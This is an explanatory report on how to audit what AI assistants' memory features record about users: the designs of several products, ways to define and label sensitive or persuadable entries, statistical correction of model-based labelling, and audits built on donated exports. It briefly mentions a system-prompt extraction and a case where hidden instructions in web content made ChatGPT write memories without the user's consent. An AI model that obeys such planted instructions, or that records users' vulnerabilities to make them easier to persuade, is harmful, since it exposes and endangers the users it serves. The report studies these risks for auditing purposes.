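# Auditing what AI assistants choose to remember about their users

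## How AI assistants write memories about their users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are chat programs built on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. On its own, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next and works from whatever text the company's software gives it. Over the past few years, the companies behind these assistants have added memory. The software keeps notes about each user and gives some of them to the model when that user returns, so a vegetarian, for example, doesn't have to mention their diet each time they ask for a recipe.

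A memory entry is a note that the assistant stores and can read in later conversations. Users can ask for one, but they seldom do. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of a sample of its entries without being asked. Some process selected those entries from everything the user said, and an audit treats each selection as behaviour that outsiders can test. The main thing to test is whether assistants tend to record what makes a person easier to harm or persuade, such as an illness, a debt or a habit of trusting the assistant.

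### From a remark to a note

Suppose a user types, "I can't sleep since the divorce, give me a quick dinner recipe." This disclosure contains at least three facts: the user sleeps badly, has divorced, and wants a quick dinner. It arguably contains a fourth, that the divorce caused the bad sleep. Only the wish for a quick dinner is relevant to the recipe.

The next step is the write decision, the choice of whether to store something the user said or implied. The memory writer is whatever model or process decides what to store and how to word it. With three facts to choose from, the writer has eight possible selections, including storing nothing. The user may get the same reply in all eight cases, so the reply is little evidence of which facts were stored.

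The assistant also has to choose how to word the memory. "User is divorced" records a marital status. "User has had trouble sleeping since their divorce" is closer to a health record. "User is going through a hard time and may need emotional support" is an interpretation the user never offered, and it would probably be worth more to a seller than the other two.

The software stores each note, typically as a line or a paragraph of plain text. Later it retrieves notes, either by loading all of them at the start of each conversation or by selecting those that look relevant. If a note records a divorce, for example, the model may mention the divorce, answer in a gentler tone without mentioning it, or give the same answer it would have given without the note.

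It can be hard to predict how an assistant will use what it remembers. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking it to put the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large background sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of what caused it, but Willison's request did not mention the town.

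*Learning to Remember*, a survey of AI memory systems by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), divides the process into similar stages: construction, management, retrieval, and consolidation or forgetting. It adds evaluation and governance to these. The survey distinguishes memory from a long context window (room for more text in one conversation) and from a search tool, because neither requires anyone to decide what to keep, when to revise it and when to delete it. Its "write policy" heading covers who decides what to store and how confident the decider must be. In consumer products the assistant usually decides, and the companies' help pages give no threshold for how confident it must be.

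### Three designs

In the oldest of the current designs, the model saves entries during the chat. ChatGPT does this by calling a tool named "bio", which adds a line to a list. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows that each entry has a number, a date and a short sentence such as "The user lives in Seattle." The whole list then goes into the system prompt, the block of instructions and data that the model receives before the user's first message. This design could save nothing from the remark about the divorce, or it could save "User likes quick dinner recipes" or "User is recently divorced and has trouble sleeping". Each entry is written separately at a particular moment, so an auditor can match it to what the user had just typed.

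Retrieval from chat history requires no notes. The software keeps old conversations and searches them when they seem relevant to a new one. Claude offers this to paying users and shows the searches as steps in the conversation. The history includes the user's full remark about the divorce, in their own words, along with the omelette recipe. If the user asks a month later for "that quick dinner you gave me", the search may return both. This leaves almost no write decision, because the product keeps everything the user hasn't deleted and selects only when it searches.

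In background synthesis, a separate process goes over many past chats and rewrites a summary of the user, without showing each write. It can combine the remark about the divorce with a question about rent from March and a run of messages sent at three in the morning, and produce something like "User is adjusting to living alone after a divorce, has money worries and is often awake at night." The next rewrite may soften that sentence, date it ("divorced in early 2026") or drop it, and a user who didn't look in between would never know it had been there. This design is awkward to audit because an entry may not trace back to any single remark or moment of writing.

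Products combine these freely, and their labels don't always match what the software does. ChatGPT's history has a good example.

### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's users on 13 February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself". Its examples were a neighbourhood coffee shop, a kindergarten class of 25 and a toddler who loves jellyfish. OpenAI dates the feature's launch to April 2024. By 5 September, free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users all had it, and ChatGPT had begun to show a notice whenever it updated a memory.

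OpenAI has described this first system inconsistently. Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, says that saved memories "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. A help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines them as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. But the 2024 announcement said that ChatGPT could also pick up details without being asked, and a second help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, includes whatever ChatGPT "saves as useful context". Zannettou's 96% figure fits the broader description far better. Anyone who relied on the narrow definition would conclude that there were hardly any write decisions to audit.

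On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first only for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version, with only short-term continuity, from 3 June. The new setting was called "Reference chat history", which suggests retrieval, and Rehberger expected to find a search tool behind it. But Rehberger asked ChatGPT three times about specific one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and each time it had no information about them.

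Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its system prompt and found that it contained a profile of the user. On the main account, the profile held 15 notes about how the user likes answers, 8 about past topics, and 14 "helpful user insights" such as name, city and profession. It also included about 17 lines of account data (device, time of day, average message length) and everything the user had typed in roughly the last 40 conversations, but not ChatGPT's replies. The notes about preferences, topics and insights were all tagged "high" confidence. The user had no settings page for reading or correcting any of it.

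This method depends on the model reciting its prompt accurately, and it didn't always. Rehberger reports on Embrace The Red that ChatGPT sometimes moved items from one section to another, and that it once listed three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. A second account showed the same structure, though, and OpenAI confirmed the gist in 2026, when it wrote that the April 2025 update had introduced the first version of "dreaming", a background process that curates memories from past chats. So the setting relied largely on background synthesis, although its name suggested retrieval. That system could have kept the remark about the divorce both word for word among the recent messages, until newer conversations pushed it out, and as a line of "insight", for as long as the process kept it.

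Willison printed the same sections from his own account. They described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", which was fair, and as someone who often cross-checks information, which is a judgement of character drawn from many chats. He had feared that an occasional silly conversation would distort everything after it, but after reading the profile he conceded that the model showed "quite good taste" in what it kept. He complained about the lack of control, because he could read and prune the older list of saved entries but could do neither with the profile. The profile also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken. He realised that it could already tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, and had to start again. Anyone who audits an assistant from an account with existing chat history faces the same problem.

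On 4 June 2026 OpenAI announced a new memory architecture built on dreaming, first for Plus and Pro users in the United States, with other countries and the free tier to follow in the coming weeks. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth. According to the announcement, earlier versions of dreaming had never been good enough to stand alone and had only supplemented the saved entries. The new version adds a memory summary page, where users can read the highlights of what ChatGPT remembers about them, correct them, and say which topics it should raise and when. The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still draw on, according to OpenAI's help page. In late October 2026 some users could still switch back to the list of saved memories.

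OpenAI describes the aim of ChatGPT's memory as "freshness, continuity and relevance", and it measures three things. The first is whether ChatGPT uses facts from earlier conversations, for instance by suggesting flash equipment that fits an underwater photographer's camera. The second is whether it respects preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third is whether it updates memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, OpenAI's score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

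As OpenAI describes them, all three tests grade the model's answer, and none grades the decision about what to store. In the recall test, for example, the model is rewarded for using the relevant context correctly. A system could store every grief and overdraft a user had mentioned without losing points, as long as its answers were good. OpenAI may well run other tests that it hasn't described, and in 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from noting health details unless users asked it to. Still, the published measures reward knowing more about the user, and OpenAI's own demonstration shows how detailed that knowledge can be. Its sample itinerary for Singapore takes into account that the traveller dislikes cramped solo seating and has an "unusually strict" need for air conditioning.

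### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. When it brought memory to Claude's Team and Enterprise customers in September 2025, the feature was a summary of past chats, and Willison remarked on how closely it resembled OpenAI's. By the end of August 2026, according to its help page, Anthropic had moved users to a different system, and only a small number of organisations still have the summary, which is rewritten every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* now describes separate topics that Claude saves during the chat, on its own or on request. The user can open and edit each one. Claude doesn't save topics such as health unless the user opts in, so by default it should not record the sleeplessness, but it is less clear whether a divorce would also be left out.

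Google's Gemini has a list that the user controls. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to add an item by typing it into the settings or asking Gemini to remember it during a chat. Gemini also has a past-chats setting, on by default, with which it "remembers key details and preferences", according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. If a user never asks Gemini to save anything, it could remember the divorce only through the past-chats setting.

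Microsoft's Copilot also keeps saved memories. Microsoft's *Privacy controls* gives communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks as examples of what it can recall. Microsoft says the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, automatically saves key information from chats and can show a "Memory updated" notice when it does. It also updates old entries and merges related ones, as Microsoft explains on another page. Through merging, a saved line can become a short synthesis of several entries.

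### Why the write decision deserves its own audit

An assistant's note about a user is much shorter than the conversation it comes from. The first details to be lost are often the ones a later reader would need to judge the note, such as whether the user was joking, was unsure, or was only asking about a single meal.

ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details drawn from chat history can change as the system revises what is useful. Dreaming should help with facts that carry a date, such as a trip to Singapore, because the software can work out when the trip is over. Insomnia has no set end date, and few people return to a chatbot to report that they are sleeping well again, so "has trouble sleeping" may stay in memory long after it has stopped being true.

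An assistant can use a memory in tasks unrelated to the conversation it came from. Anthropic shares Claude's memory between chat and Cowork, its product for handing over longer tasks, and gives the example of drafting an update for one's manager. ChatGPT can use remembered details to word a web search. If a user mentions a divorce while asking about dinner, an entry about it could be available to the assistant during either task.

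Deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it. The same holds for Claude's entries and, according to Microsoft, for the saved memories of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before Claude moved to separate entries, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's daily summary. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat and any other source that contains it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If the user deletes only the chat, an auditor may have nothing left to check the saved memory against. Checking whether deletion always works as described takes tests on live accounts.

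Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete past chats, and if the user turns it on again later, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. It can therefore create a memory from a remark months after the user made it. Claude doesn't go back and create memories from conversations held while memory was paused.

Auditors need to test an assistant's answers, because a note may do no harm until an answer uses it, but there are also reasons to examine the notes themselves. An answer depends on the question, what the software retrieved and which model was running, so a note can go unused through a hundred conversations about recipes before it matters. A single decision to write a note can affect all of those later conversations, and someone with access to the account can read the note even if no answer uses it. The case for testing answers instead of notes is strongest for pure retrieval, where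 there is no selective writing to examine and an audit has to look at what the search returns.

### What a store contains and what its writer prefers

Suppose an auditor opens a user's memory and finds 100 entries, 20 of them about health. To determine whether the memory writer records statements about health at a higher rate than statements about other subjects, the auditor also has to know which of the user's statements were not recorded.

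Three invented users have each made 1,000 statements to an assistant, and each has exactly this store, with one entry per recorded statement. They differ only in how much they talked about their health. The selection ratio is the share of sensitive statements that the writer recorded, divided by the share of other statements it recorded.

| User | Health statements made | Share recorded | Other statements made | Share recorded | Selection ratio |
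|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 10% | 800 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 50 | 40% | 950 | 8.4% | 4.8 |
| Chloe | 500 | 4% | 500 | 16% | 0.25 |

Ana's memory writer recorded health statements at about the same rate as other statements. Ben's recorded them at almost five times the rate of other statements, and Chloe's mostly left them out. Someone who saw only the three memory stores could not tell the writers apart.

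The opposite mistake is also possible. A writer that saves every sensitive statement can still produce a store that looks harmless, with two sensitive entries in a hundred, if the user made only two such statements. Entries can also appear for reasons unrelated to the writer's tendencies. Rehberger has shown that hidden instructions in outside content, such as a web page the assistant reads, can trigger ChatGPT's bio tool without the user's consent.

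Both questions matter, for different reasons. If a stranger gets into Ana's account, her 20 health entries expose her as much as Ben's expose him, even though her assistant didn't favour health facts. Measuring preference helps auditors decide what to fix. If an assistant records illness and debt only because people talk about them, the remedy is a rule about what to leave out. If it records them disproportionately, something in its instructions or training has taught it to, and a rule may only hide the cause. Even a high ratio needs careful interpretation, because there are good reasons to favour some sensitive facts. For example, a nut allergy is more worth remembering than a passing remark about the weather.

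## Defining and labelling the entries an audit looks for

Before calculating a selection ratio, an auditor has to decide which statements and entries count as sensitive. Definitions differ on an entry such as "User has €9,000 of credit card debt." European data protection law doesn't list debt as a specially protected subject, and a scheme based on mental states also excludes the entry because it describes no thought or feeling. A list based on what people want an assistant to forget includes it under finances. Three auditors who each applied one of these definitions correctly could therefore report three different counts for the same store.

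### Three ways to define a sensitive entry

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data very widely, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Memory belongs to an account, so nearly every entry about an identifiable user qualifies, including a taste for quick dinners. Zannettou reports personal data in only 28% of ChatGPT's entries, but that study used a sensible, narrower definition. Its labelling instructions covered items such as names, addresses and economic or social identity, and gave a language preference as an example of something non-personal. The legal definition may well stay as it is, since the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep it, ahead of negotiations on the final text, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

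The narrow definition is in Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lists "special categories" of data. They cover a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, genetics, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with biometric data used to identify someone. Because the list is closed, two people can usually agree whether an entry falls under it. But it excludes entries about debt, loneliness, grief or dependence on an assistant, unless they also reveal something about health.

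Even a closed list is harder to apply when an entry only implies a sensitive trait. Inside Privacy, a law blog, describes a case before the EU's Court of Justice in which publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation. The court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive trait also belong to the special categories. By the same reasoning, "User cooks halal meals" might count as data about religion. An auditor has to decide how many steps of deduction to allow and write down the rule before labelling any entries.

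The mental-state scheme comes from child psychology. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) catalogues 220 tests for children up to the age of five. The tests measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what people (including oneself) think and feel. The review sorts what they measure into seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone perceives or experiences), knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication such as sarcasm.

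Zannettou applied these seven categories to memory entries because a legal list has no obvious place for entries such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The categories cover that entry, but a count of psychological entries is a poor substitute for a count of vulnerabilities. The categories also include "User wants to learn the guitar", which is a desire, and two of Zannettou's own examples: a user who hadn't known what a Gantt chart was (knowledge) and one who compared their hair to a basket of bananas (non-literal communication). They exclude "User has rheumatoid arthritis" because it describes a physical condition rather than a state of mind.

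For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in the United States who had used a conversational AI for at least a month and had at some point wanted it to forget something. Each participant described one to three such incidents without repeating the sensitive message itself. The survey produced 179 incidents from 146 people.

Three researchers independently coded the same 30 incidents, then agreed on 14 categories. Two of them coded the rest and added a fifteenth category, stigmatised or taboo activities, for incidents that didn't fit. No new categories appeared after the first 96 participants, so the team recruited another 50 to test the list and again found none. The two researchers then coded the incidents independently with the finished list. Their agreement was strong, with a kappa of 0.83, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect.

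Many of the 15 categories are familiar: identifying details, health, finances, legal proceedings, sensitive career matters, sexual and intimate bodily information, ethnic background, and ideological beliefs. Others cover romantic relationships, family, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and traumatic events. The list also includes emotionally vulnerable disclosure (loneliness, shame, despair, emotional dependence) and negative self-image (feeling unattractive or incompetent), neither of which appears in Article 9.

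These incidents don't show how common each category is. Xu and colleagues included only people who already had something they wanted forgotten, and some participants described more incidents than others. Even if a third of the incidents had involved health, health might not make up a third of what people tell assistants or of what assistants store. Xu and colleagues therefore don't report the frequencies as estimates of prevalence. The survey also depended on what participants could remember and had recognised as a problem.

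The list probably has a gap because it depends on regret, and people regret what embarrasses or worries them. A user who trusts an assistant completely on medical questions has little reason to wish it would forget that trust, though a manipulator would want to know about it. The list also includes names and workplaces, which on their own rarely make someone easier to exploit. It is still the best of the three starting points for finding vulnerabilities, provided that the labeller also asks whether each fact would make the user easier to harm. The labeller would then exclude a first name but keep debt, addiction and bereavement.

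### A working definition of a persuadable belief

None of these schemes has a label for persuadable beliefs, the recorded beliefs, doubts and habits of trust that would help someone change the user's mind or behaviour. The "belief" label in Zannettou comes closest, but it covers anyone's model of reality, self-concept or values, so "User believes in hard work" would get it. The example given for the label is an entry about a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they have little money and can't easily see their doctors. Someone who saw only "belief" in a table of results would not know that the entry recorded reliance on the assistant, money trouble and a barrier to medical care.

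An auditor therefore needs a separate definition. One workable version counts an entry if it shows at least one of these signs:

- A weakly held or false belief. "User is unsure whether to vaccinate their son" suggests that a push in either direction might work. "User believes antibiotics cure colds" gives the seller of a bogus remedy something to build on.
- Recorded reliance on the assistant, as in "User follows the assistant's investment suggestions without checking them."
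- A recorded susceptibility, meaning something that tends to move the user, such as flattery, urgency or fear of disappointing people.

An entry gets this label only if it contains words about how firmly the user holds a belief, how far they trust the assistant, or what sways them, and the labeller must be able to quote those words. Almost any fact can help a persuader, so a definition that included every useful fact would cover most of the store and measure nothing. For example, "User likes jazz" could help someone sell the user concert tickets, but it does not qualify. "User is a committed vegetarian" does not qualify either, because it suggests that persuasion would be hard. The definition also excludes some facts that a persuader would want, such as a firm party loyalty, but ideological beliefs already have their own label in the list of 15.

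To label a user's belief as false, the labeller has to know what is true. A language model doing the labelling may make the same mistake as the user, and informed people disagree on some questions. It is safer to label a belief as false only when a named reference settles the matter, and to label the user's doubts separately from errors, because a firmly held error may be easy to exploit and very hard to correct, while a user in doubt could be persuaded either way.

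These signs are untested, so an auditor who adopts them should check how often two people labelling the same entries agree before trusting any count. The label also doesn't mean the assistant was wrong to remember something, since remembering that a parent is unsure about a vaccine could help it give a better answer next time.

### What else to record about each entry

An audit needs three content labels: vulnerability, with the relevant category from the list of 15; emotional state, including harmless ones such as excitement about a holiday; and persuadable belief. An entry can have several labels or none. The labeller should then record four facts about how the entry came about and whom it describes.

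One distinction is whether the user stated the information or the memory writer inferred it. Zannettou uses a five-point scale: directly stated, paraphrased, logically inferred, weakly supported, and unsupported or contradicted. When a user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT recorded that they wanted to improve their energy levels through diet, which counted as logically inferred. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the entry "User likes Nirvana" counted as only weakly supported. The score depends on how much of the record the labeller can see. The average was 3.4 out of 5 when the labeller saw only the message that triggered the entry, and 4.25 when it saw the user's full history. One entry containing a user's name looked unsupported, probably because the name was in an uploaded file that the labelling model never received.

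The labeller should also note whether the information was passing or lasting. Zannettou does this by category, treating emotions and percepts as passing and desires, intentions, knowledge and beliefs as more durable. That works on average, but some emotions, such as a fear of failure, can last for decades, and some desires, such as wanting a quick dinner, end the same evening. Labelling each entry separately avoids this problem and lets the auditor compare the entry's wording with the user's. If someone types "I'm lonely this week" and the store reads "User is lonely", the memory writer has recorded a passing state as a lasting one.

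An audit also needs to record whom each entry describes. In interviews by Xu and colleagues, one participant pointed out that a fictional character's trauma could count as sensitive and still be something a novelist wanted the assistant to keep. Another raised the issue of personal information about other people. The instructions Xu and colleagues gave their labelling models don't automatically exclude fiction, so an auditor who reuses them needs a separate label for the person or character described.

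Finally, an audit can label each entry by whether the user asked for it. Zannettou searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and treated everything else as unrequested. A search like this makes mistakes in both directions. "Do you remember that film?" contains a trigger word but doesn't ask for an entry, while "From now on, call me Sam" is arguably a request without one. Zannettou also lists only English trigger words, but 30 of the 65 users with memories wrote mainly in other languages. If the search had no translations, it missed some requests, and the finding that 96% of entries were unrequested is somewhat too high. Most entries would still be unrequested, though, unless the search missed a great many requests.

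### Six entries, labelled

These entries are invented. The "hard time" entry comes from the remark about dinner and divorce discussed earlier.

| What the user typed | Entry | Stated or inferred | Passing or lasting | About | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I owe €9,000 on my cards, help me budget." | "User has €9,000 of credit card debt." | Stated | Lasting | User | No |
| "I can't sleep since the divorce, give me a quick dinner recipe." | "User is going through a hard time and may need emotional support." | Inferred | Probably passing | User | No |
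| "You explain my test results better than my doctor, so I go with what you say." | "User trusts the assistant over their doctor on test results." | Stated | Lasting | User | No |
| "Remember that my mum has dementia and lives with us." | "User's mother has dementia and lives with the user." | Stated | Lasting | Mother and user | Yes |
| "Next scene, please. Rosa starts drinking again after the funeral." | "Rosa started drinking again after a funeral." | Stated | Unclear | Fictional character | No |
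| "Is the course still half price tonight? Countdowns get me every time." | "User tends to buy when a discount is about to expire." | Stated, reworded | Lasting | User | No |

The different definitions then give these content labels:

| Entry | GDPR special category | Mental state | Category from Xu and colleagues | Sign of a persuadable belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | None | None | Finances | None |
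| Hard time | Health, doubtful | Emotion, doubtful | Emotional vulnerability | None |
| Test results | Health, arguable | Belief | Health | Reliance |
| Mother's dementia | Health (the mother's) | None | Health, family | None |
| Rosa's drinking | None | None | Stigmatised activity, adverse event | None |
| Expiring discounts | None | None | Finances, arguable | Susceptibility |

The entry about test results is ambiguous because it shows that the user has had medical tests but not what they found. The dementia entry is about the mother's health, but it also suggests that the user may be caring for her, which could be a vulnerability of their own. The entry about Rosa omits that she is a fictional character, so someone reading only the store would take her for a friend with a drinking problem. Auditors should label entries like these from the original conversation if they can see it, and otherwise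 mark them "unclear" rather than guess.

### Labelling with a language model

People can label a few hundred entries by hand, but for thousands, auditors usually use a language model. The model gets the definitions, some examples and one entry at a time, and returns a yes or no for each category. Xu and colleagues told their models to judge meaning instead of matching keywords, and not to infer conditions or beliefs that the text didn't directly support. Zannettou required an exact quotation for every GDPR label so that a person could check it quickly. For mental states, the model checked in a second pass whether the entry supported each label it had proposed.

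Validation means having people label a sample without seeing the model's answers, then comparing the two sets of labels. Xu and colleagues did this with 1,300 messages: 50 synthetic and 20 real ones for each category, plus 250 that weren't sensitive. Three researchers each gave every message 15 yes-or-no labels, and the majority vote became the reference answer. They were unanimous on 93.2% of the 19,500 decisions.

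A labeller's sensitivity is the share of truly sensitive items it flags, and its specificity is the share of other items it leaves unflagged. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the four models tested, had a sensitivity of 0.944. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two measures, was also 0.944, so its specificity must have been about the same. Only 66% of its flags were correct, because the right answer was "no" in about nine in ten decisions, and even a small error rate on those produced many false alarms.

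The model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.971 on decisions where the researchers were unanimous to 0.660 on those where they were split. They agreed least about adverse life events, where one point of dispute was whether a severe workplace injury qualified. A better model wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because the definition leaves the answer open. An auditor can narrow the definition or report two rates, one with the disputed entries and one without.

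Raw agreement between a model and people can hide the model's labelling errors. If 5% of entries are sensitive, a model that flags nothing still agrees with a perfect human labeller on 95% of all entries. An audit should publish the model's sensitivity and specificity for each label, along with the number of human-checked entries used to calculate each figure.

### Correcting the count

With those two numbers an auditor can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to labels from language models. The labeller's flags come from two places: sensitive entries that it catches, and other entries that it flags by mistake. As shares of all entries, these add up to the observed rate:

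observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Moving the last term to the left and dividing leaves the correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

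Suppose a model flags 7% of entries, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate of sensitive entries is then 0.04 / 0.87, or about 4.6%. In a store of 1,000 entries, 46 would be sensitive, and the model would catch about 41 of them. It would also flag about 29 of the other 954, so roughly four in ten of its 70 flags would be false alarms.

The problem gets worse for rarer entries. Suppose the model flags 0.7% of entries as persuadable beliefs, with a specificity of 0.99 and the same sensitivity. The formula gives −0.3%, which is impossible. A labeller with that specificity would flag about ten entries in a store of 1,000 with no persuadable beliefs, so seven flags don't show that a store contains any, though a few of them may be real. The easiest remedy is for people to read every flagged entry and remove the false alarms, which takes a few minutes for seven entries.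 The auditor can then correct for missed entries by dividing the confirmed rate by the sensitivity.

Published error rates suggest that 0.99 is optimistic. With the sensitivity and specificity measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both 0.944, a category present in 1% of entries would appear to be in about 6.5% of them. Most of the messages in that test were sensitive in some way, which makes false alarms more likely than in an ordinary store full of recipes and spreadsheets. Specificity on memory entries could therefore be higher, but it has to be measured directly.

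Missed entries can distort a count just as badly. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that one model used to check the work of automated transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a labeller has a sensitivity of 0.2 and never raises a false alarm, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%, and an observed rate near zero is weak evidence that the entries are rare.

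### How far to trust the correction

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well the auditor knows the error rates. When the true rate is low, an error in specificity matters far more than an equal error in sensitivity. If the specificity in the 7% example were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the estimate would fall from 4.6% to 3.5%. Lowering the sensitivity by 0.01 would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample by hand and using it to decide how many sensitive and ordinary entries to check next. When sensitive entries are rare, that usually means checking many more ordinary ones.

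A labelled sample of realistic size can leave a lot of doubt about a model's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, close to the values assumed above. But that specificity is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. In the example with an observed 7%, a specificity of 0.99 would put the true rate at 6.7%, and one of 0.91 would make it indistinguishable from zero. An audit should include this uncertainty in its published range, as that study does by recalculating the result 10,000 times with resampled data.

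A poor labeller makes the correction unstable. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the range can widen sharply when sensitivity plus specificity is only a little above 1. If both are 0.6, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

The error rates must also apply to the same unit as the count. Users with memories in Zannettou's sample averaged about 32 entries. If a labeller wrongly flags 3% of harmless entries, a user with 32 harmless entries has about a 62% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. An auditor who reports the share of users with a sensitive entry therefore can't reuse the correction for the share of entries that are sensitive. An auditor who labels both chat messages and memory entries also can't assume the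 same error rates hold for both, since a message may be a rambling paragraph and an entry is often one short line.

When an audit compares assistants, the auditor should measure the labeller's error rates separately for each one. If one assistant writes terse notes and another writes paragraphs, the labeller may make more mistakes on one of them and create a false difference between them. Small differences can also depend on very few labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of 600 labels was enough to reduce one measured difference to zero.

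## Auditing memory records that users have exported

After choosing the labels, an auditor needs real memory entries to apply them to. OpenAI doesn't publish any, but ChatGPT users can get copies of their own data. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to the personal data a company holds about them, and OpenAI's export button also works for users elsewhere. In two audits of ChatGPT's memory, users downloaded their data and gave it to researchers, who call this method data donation.

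### From an export to a list of entries

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the donation behind Zannettou's entries. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the researchers collected data from 300 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Participants needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. They followed instructions on a donation website to request their data and upload it. They received $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey, other files and a few extras. About half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply, so those donors presumably depended on OpenAI offering everyone the same export.

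A ChatGPT export stores each conversation as a chain of messages, some of which never appear on the user's screen. Each message has a "parent" field that identifies the one before it. Suppose the remark about the divorce and dinner had produced an entry under ChatGPT's older design. After the user's message, the export would contain a message from ChatGPT to the bio tool with the text of the entry, then the tool's confirmation ("model set context updated"), and then the recipe. Zannettou searched for the confirmation and followed the parent fields back to the entry's text and then to the user's message.

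An auditor learns much more from exported records than from the list of memories in a user's settings. The export includes the words that triggered each memory and everything the user said that ChatGPT didn't save to memory. Zannettou had enough exported records to train open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writer.

The method recovers writes, though, and these can differ from what is in memory now. The bio tool also revises and deletes entries, so a list of its calls can include several versions of one fact, as well as entries that the user has since removed. Missing entries are a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can't restore a deleted chat, so the record of the write is lost even though the entry can stay in memory. People probably delete sensitive chats more readily than mundane ones, so donated records are likely to understate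 how much sensitive material ChatGPT holds. An auditor could measure the gap by asking donors to copy the memory list from their settings on the day they export.

### Consent, storage and people who never agreed

Karnam and colleagues told donors about the risks and obtained explicit consent. They didn't collect the file with the user's name, email address and phone number, though people also reveal their identities in their chats. The team stores the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. Zannettou has published the code but not the entries, so other researchers can repeat the method with new donors but can't check the original labels.

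Labelling creates its own privacy problem, because sending a donor's messages to a language model may disclose them to another company. Zannettou used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the messages went only to the company that already had them. Zannettou also sent them through a university account whose data OpenAI doesn't use for training. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, avoided the problem by running an open model offline.

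They used a second set of donated data, which Garimella's audit also used. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who describe it in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected it between December 2025 and February 2026 from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online work. A script on the donor's device removed names and email addresses before the upload. After the upload, according to Zaman and Hoque, software also replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders.

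Some personal details seem to have remained despite all this. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted names in 1,770 entries and a postcode or address in 29. A few of the names may be placeholders that the labelling model labelled as names, but Garimella also found a student's database username and password in plain text.

Donors can consent only for themselves. Garimella found 703 entries, 5.8% of the total, that identify a real person other than the user. These entries came from 205 of the 766 users with entries (27%). They include children's names and ages, spouses' employers, and the behaviour of former partners. None of the people identified agreed to ChatGPT storing this information or to a researcher copying it.

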